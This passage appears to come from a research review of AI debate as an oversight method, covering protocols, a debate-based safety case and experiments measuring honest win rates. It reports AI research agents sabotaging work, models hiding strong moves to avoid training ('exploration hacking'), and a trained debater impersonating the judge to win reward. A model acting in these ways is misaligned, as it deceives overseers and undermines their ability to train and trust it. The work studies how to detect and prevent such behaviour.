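The protocols in earlier sections prevent some stalling by limiting the number of rounds, and most also make Bob attack part of Alice's argument instead of starting an endless one of his own. But the honest side still loses if a false rebuttal changes the human's answer to the last question.

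### Must the debaters be matched, and one of them truthful?

Chen and colleagues are only partly right to object that debate needs equally able models, one of them truthful. Doubly-efficient debate allows the dishonest debater unlimited time, and the theorems don't assume that either debater has a truthful character. The debate rewards honest play, so a debater that cares only about winning has a reason to play honestly when it is on the correct side.

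But prover-estimator debate does need roughly matched debaters, and in every protocol, rewarding honest play doesn't guarantee that training will produce it.

The single-prover protocols of Chen and colleagues have an advantage here. When their conditions on the computation or the oracle hold, a badly trained prover may fail to defend true claims, but the judge's own checks will still reject most false ones.

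### Where the guarantee fits in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for example by reporting false results. They say that the argument isn't strong with current techniques. It rests on four claims:

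| Claim | Evidence it would need | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training has reached an approximate equilibrium | A proof that efficient strategies exist, and signs that further training gains little | No reliable way to show that the debaters have explored enough |
| At equilibrium, the agent's answers are mostly correct | A theorem about the protocol, and tests of human judgement | Systematic human error, and questions without stable arguments |
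| The error rate stays low during use | Continued debate and retraining | Retraining comes too late if a single error can do great harm |
| Errors this rare can't cause unacceptable harm | An analysis of how many bad actions serious harm would take | Errors that work together |

A theorem about debate can provide only part of the evidence for the first two claims. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) also shows that a correct verdict leaves debaters some freedom in which true arguments they present.

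#### Moves that the debaters never try

Training may appear to have settled because a model avoids certain moves. Suppose Bob knows a strong counterargument but never uses it. Training then has no chance to reinforce it, and his win rate levels off as if he had nothing left to learn. When a model does this to avoid being changed by training, researchers call it exploration hacking.

Buhl and colleagues want evidence that the debaters aren't giving up large rewards in this way, but they don't yet know how to get it. One idea is to keep Alice fixed and train Bob further. If Alice's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence against exploration hacking, though the same thing would happen if Bob were still avoiding a move. Another idea is to take many samples from a model the developers trust and see how much reward the best samples earn.

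#### Why the stakes have to be low

The sketch covers only low-stakes uses, in which a few bad actions can't do serious harm. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends out a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. Debates assess the agent's actions throughout, and the developers regularly retrain it on the results. They use the paper only if it passes every debate in a further series.

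Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, 1% of them are bad, and sabotage takes 50 bad actions. The average run contains only ten, but the agent could still take 50 bad actions in every fifth run and none in the others. Besides a low average error rate, the developers therefore need evidence that bad actions don't cluster within a run, unless the rate is so low that clustering doesn't matter. With an error rate of 0.01%, for example, at most one run in 500 could contain 50 bad actions.

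## Measuring how often the honest side wins

Definition 4.1 sets a minimum for the honest side's chance of winning, whatever its opponent does. To test whether real models meet that minimum, an experimenter has to match a debater that follows the honest strategy against an opponent that tries to win by any means, and count how often the honest debater wins. Most published experiments instead report how often the judge reaches the correct verdict.

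### Judge accuracy and the honest win rate

Suppose Alice answers 1,000 questions and gets 950 right. The judge accepts all of her correct answers. Bob honestly objects to the 50 wrong ones but convinces the judge only ten times.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's answer is correct | 950 | 0 |
| Alice's answer is wrong | 40 | 10 |

The judge is right 96% of the time, but only because Alice is usually right. When Alice is wrong and Bob is honest, Bob wins only 20% of debates. If Alice learned in training that wrong answers are easier to produce and win 80% of the time, she might give more of them. If she gave only wrong answers and Bob still won just 20% of debates, the judge's accuracy would fall to 20%.

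*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) makes the same point with a judge who believes whatever a model says. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so this judge would be over 90% accurate without supervising anything.

One proposed measure is how much better a model scores by arguing for the true answer than for the false one. If the judge gives a truthful model's answer a probability of 0.8 and a lying model's answer 0.6, the difference in log scores is ln 0.8 − ln 0.6, or about 0.29. The truthful model scores higher, although the judge still thinks the lying model's answer is more likely right than wrong. If we read the two probabilities as Alice's chances of winning with a true claim and with a false one, they miss the thresholds of Definition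 4.1, but the judge could fix that by overturning some of her wins.

Accuracy equals the honest win rate if the experimenter assigns one debater the true answer and the other the false one, and the judge has to pick between them. Even then, an average can hide a failure in one role. In the detective-story debates of Liu and colleagues, judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. There were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so differences between the stories may explain some of the gap. A tester should still report the honest win rate separately for Alice and Bob, because completeness and soundness are separate requirements.

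Low accuracy doesn't refute a theorem either, since the debater on the correct side may not have played the honest strategy.

### The MNIST experiment of 2018

Irving and colleagues ran the first debate experiment on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Only the debaters saw the whole image. One named the true digit and the other named a false one, and they took turns revealing single pixels until the judge had seen four or six. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen pixels. The debater whose digit it rated higher won.

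| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest win rate, lie fixed in advance | Honest win rate, lie not fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

With six pixels, the judge picked the right digit from ten options 59.4% of the time, and the honest debater won 88.9% of the time when the judge compared only two digits. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The paper describes these differences as a rise in accuracy, but the two figures in each pair come from different tasks.

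A debater chooses which pixels to reveal but can't lie about their brightness, which comes from the image. The choice of pixels can still mislead the judge, and the liar often passed off a 4 as a 9 or a 5 as an 8. The rules allowed only nonzero pixels, so the honest debater couldn't refute an 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink. Each pixel corresponds to a truthful oracle answer in the theorems, but the judge can still draw the wrong conclusion from the pixels.

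The liar in this experiment was unusually strong. Before each move, both players searched through 10,000 continuations and used the judge to evaluate them. When the liar had to name its digit in advance, it played a separate game for each of the nine false digits, and Irving and colleagues counted the image as a win for the liar if it won any of them. The 88.9% is therefore the share of images on which the honest debater beat all nine lies, as played by this search.

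Requiring the liar to name a digit in advance made a large difference. Without this requirement, the liar won if the judge guessed any wrong digit, and could change which digit to aim for as the game went on. An honest debater who moved first won only 51.0% of four-pixel games under those rules. In the whole-transcript protocol, Alice's written transcript serves the same purpose, since it stops her from changing her claims after Bob attacks.

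The experiment meets the requirement of a committed claim and comes close to testing the best opponent. It does not meet the requirement of a reliable final check, because the judge has systematic blind spots. It involves no trained debaters, so it gives no evidence on whether training would produce the honest strategy.

### Debates about a hidden text

The best-known early studies with language models simulated stronger debaters by giving them a text that the judge couldn't read. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate about a hidden text helped judges more than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger language models also helped weaker judges, and that the judges did better when the debaters were more persuasive. Carro, Mester and colleagues review this work in *Humans Correct Their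 Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026).

Also in 2024, a team led by Zachary Kenton removed the hidden text from some tasks. Debate then no longer consistently beat a judge who answered alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* suggests that some of the earlier benefit came from debaters finding evidence for the judge rather than better checking of arguments.

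A debater who reveals a passage the judge has never seen supplies missing information. In the theorems on doubly-efficient debate, the judge can look up any part of the input and needs the honest debater only to say where to look. A high win rate with a hidden text therefore doesn't show that an honest debater can direct a judge to the one false step in a long computation.

Because Khan's debates assign the sides, judge accuracy measures how often the honest debater wins, but only against models told to defend a false answer. Li and colleagues describe all three set-ups as "inspired by theoretical debate protocols", but none of them gives the honest debater a strategy that is proven to win.

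*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) went further by training the debaters to win. According to Kenton and colleagues, it used reading-comprehension questions with two possible answers, and each debater defended the wrong answer half the time. This training pushes the dishonest debater to improve, as the guarantee requires, but the debate still had no fixed rule for deciding the winner.

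### Stronger debaters without training

Carro and colleagues tested debates with human judges and no hidden text. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, with one defending a true statement and the other a false one. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words. The judges weren't experts, and about half of them started with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

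Judges chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. Consultancy didn't improve accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Since the judges had to choose between one true and one false statement, 57.6% is also the honest debater's win rate. That rate would match 53 correct verdicts out of 92, which would give a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 67%. The experiment is good evidence that debate improved judges' answers, but weaker evidence that the honest side wins more often than it loses.

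AI judges gave mixed results. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that may be due to chance. These judges already knew most of the answers, so their final accuracy reflects their own knowledge as well as the debate.

An honest debater and a dishonest one argued before a judge who knew less than they did. The dishonest debater followed a prompt and had no training in how to fool these judges, so one trained against them might do better. The debaters also argued freely instead of narrowing the dispute to something the judge could check, so an honest debater might do better with a better protocol.

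*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) varied the strength of the judge and the debaters on questions that test common misconceptions. The judge's success rose with its general ability, while the debaters' success stayed constant as they got stronger. This is encouraging when the judge is capable, but the study used a simple form of debate that assumes both debaters faithfully argue against each other.

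#### A critic who may agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* does not assign either debater to lie. A proposer solves a programming or logic problem, and a critic decides whether to agree. The judges' score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to how well they identify correct and incorrect solutions. Compared with letting the proposer argue alone, adding the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairs of models and had no clear effect in the other two.

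In the three successful pairs, the rate at which judges accepted wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 points. Judges benefited when they checked the critic's objection, but in the two unsuccessful pairs they tended to summarise it instead. Further rebuttals made no measurable difference.

The results show that a helpful critic can improve a weak judge's verdicts. But the critic had no incentive to attack a correct solution, and both models could win, so the game wasn't zero-sum. The results therefore don't measure how an honest proposer would fare against a critic trying to win.

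### Training the debaters to win

In their main mathematics debates, Kenton and colleagues based the rewards on the judge's verdicts, not on the correct answers. For comparison, they also trained Alice on her own.

Without Bob, Alice learned to deceive the judge. She inserted comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, first in a few solutions and eventually in almost all of them. Her reward rose while her solutions got worse. With Bob present, this didn't happen, and her accuracy reached 74.7% and held steady, compared with a peak of 72.6% without him. Basing her reward on the correct answers gave 77.3%.

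These figures describe Alice's mathematics, so they aren't honest win rates. To calculate honest win rates, we would need the share of correct solutions that the judge accepted despite Bob's attack and the share of wrong solutions that it rejected. Kenton and colleagues combine both kinds of verdict in the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. In the example with 1,000 answers, the judge is 96% accurate, but the coefficient is only 0.44.

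The coefficient stayed stable for much longer with Bob than without him, which is evidence that training didn't steadily teach the debaters to fool the judge. It doesn't establish that both honest win rates were above one half, because the coefficient can be stable even when the honest debater does poorly on one side.

The experiment meets two requirements that studies with prompted liars don't: both debaters trained to win, and one side's gain was the other's loss. But it breaks the rule that the judge should check only the disputed step, because the judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was correct. Even if Bob found a real error in her reasoning, the answer could still be right by luck, and the judge might have to solve the whole problem to find out.

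Kenton and colleagues also describe a concurrent project in which Alice's solutions improved while Bob learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. So the two measures can diverge in practice as well as in an invented example.

#### Does Bob have to train too?

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied a substitute for training that takes less compute. A model wrote 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, and the judge estimated the probability that the solution was correct for every pair. To imitate a stronger Bob, the researchers favoured critiques that lowered this probability most. To imitate a stronger Alice, they favoured solutions whose probability stayed highest under critique.

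This approximates the max–min game from the definition of the guarantee, in which Alice chooses a solution and Bob chooses his best reply. The approximation covers only moves that the model writes in 50 attempts, so it may miss a rare trick that training could make common.

On programming questions without a critic, favouring the solutions the judge liked best raised Alice's win rate but lowered her accuracy. Adding a critic prevented this, but choosing the most damaging critiques gave no clear improvement over an ordinary critic. The study used 28 questions, so it could have missed a small effect.

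Kenton and colleagues got worse results in preliminary experiments, where untrained critics did no better than no critic at all. Both findings may be right. An ordinary critic may catch most of Alice's errors when she picks from a few dozen solutions, but over thousands of training steps she has time to learn what a fixed critic misses. The longer test is more informative about whether a guarantee holds against every opponent.

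### A protocol with a theorem behind it

Guan and Hou came closer to the theory by training language models to play prover-estimator debate about long texts. A stronger AI model replaced the human who judges the last sub-claim.

Bob trained in every iteration and Alice in every fifth, following the advice to update Bob more often. The main run lasted up to 100 iterations. Bob's training minimised the squared difference between his probability and the right answer, a measure called the Brier score. Lower scores are better, and a debater who always says 50% scores 0.25.

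Neither debater learned much. Bob's score kept fluctuating, and his accuracy stayed near 60%. Alice's strategy barely changed, and her average reward was mostly negative. In a sample debate, her sub-claims drifted away from the claim they were supposed to support, and Bob's probabilities stayed close to 50%. Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better than the original 1-billion-parameter model.

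| What the theorem needs | What happened |
|---|---|
| Bob's probabilities are hard to distinguish from the truth | They didn't reliably improve |
| Alice can offer stable splits | Her sub-claims often didn't fit together |
| Bob is close to his best reply | Neither debater adapted much to the other |
| The final answers are reliable | The AI judge's answers were noisy |

The test was easier than the theorem's setting in one respect, because Bob received correct labels for the sub-claims during training, whereas in the protocol a human judges only the last one. Guan and Hou also tested a different protocol, since they worked from the uncorrected 2025 preprint and let Bob treat sub-claims as independent instead of giving a joint distribution.

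Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural and that the models' small size doesn't fully explain it. The evidence for this is thin because all their models were small, the largest was trained for only 120 iterations, and the debates were shallow. If Alice never learns to exploit Bob, the experiment can't show whether Bob would withstand her if she did. It does show that a reward that favours honesty in theory may be too noisy for a model to learn from.

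They also didn't test obfuscated arguments, which are the reason for using this protocol. A test would need debates with an error planted where neither side could find it, and a trained Alice trying to benefit from it.

The rewinding protocol of Guan, Kalai and colleagues is also supported by a proof, but its single prover has no opponent, so its MNIST test can't measure how often the honest side wins.

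### What a win or a loss can prove

Suppose an honest debater wins all 300 debates against one dishonest opponent. If the questions are an independent random sample, we can be 95% confident that this opponent wins less than 1% of debates on questions of the same kind. But another opponent might win every time with a trick that the first never tried. Even testing a thousand opponents would not establish the interactive-proof guarantee, because it covers every strategy, including those that no current model can find.

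A single strong dishonest strategy, however, can show that a condition fails. In the whole-transcript protocol with a deterministic judge, an honest debater should never lose, so one loss is enough. The protocol for judges whose answers vary allows a liar to win up to two debates in five, so the experimenter needs more losses as evidence. If a liar's true win rate were 40%, the chance of winning at least 60 of 100 independent debates would be below one in 10,000.

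This makes training an opponent more useful than collecting many prompted ones. The experimenter can fix the honest debater and train only the liar, rewarding it for every win. An experimenter who selects the most successful of several liars should retest it on new debates. If the honest side's true win rate is 60% against each of 100 opponents, and each opponent plays 50 debates, the honest side's lowest observed win rate will typically be around 43% by chance alone.

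Kenton and colleagues found a strategy of this kind in their early runs, when Bob's critiques had no word limit and he won on almost every problem. Most of Alice's solutions in the main experiments were correct, so Bob was almost certainly defeating correct solutions as well as wrong ones. This result contradicts no theorem, because none applied to the debate, but it does contradict the hypothesis that, for that judge and those rules, lying is harder than refuting a lie.

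When a theorem says the honest debater should win, a loss also helps the designer find which of its conditions failed. Suppose Alice wins a whole-transcript debate with a false claim against Bob, the honest debater. If Bob challenged a correct step, he failed to carry out the honest strategy. If he named the false step and the human approved it, the human's answer differed from the oracle's. If he found nothing to challenge because his transcript matched hers, both debaters made the same wrong prediction. Training Bob further may fix the first problem, but the second requires better human answers, and the third requires human checks on steps that neither debater disputes.
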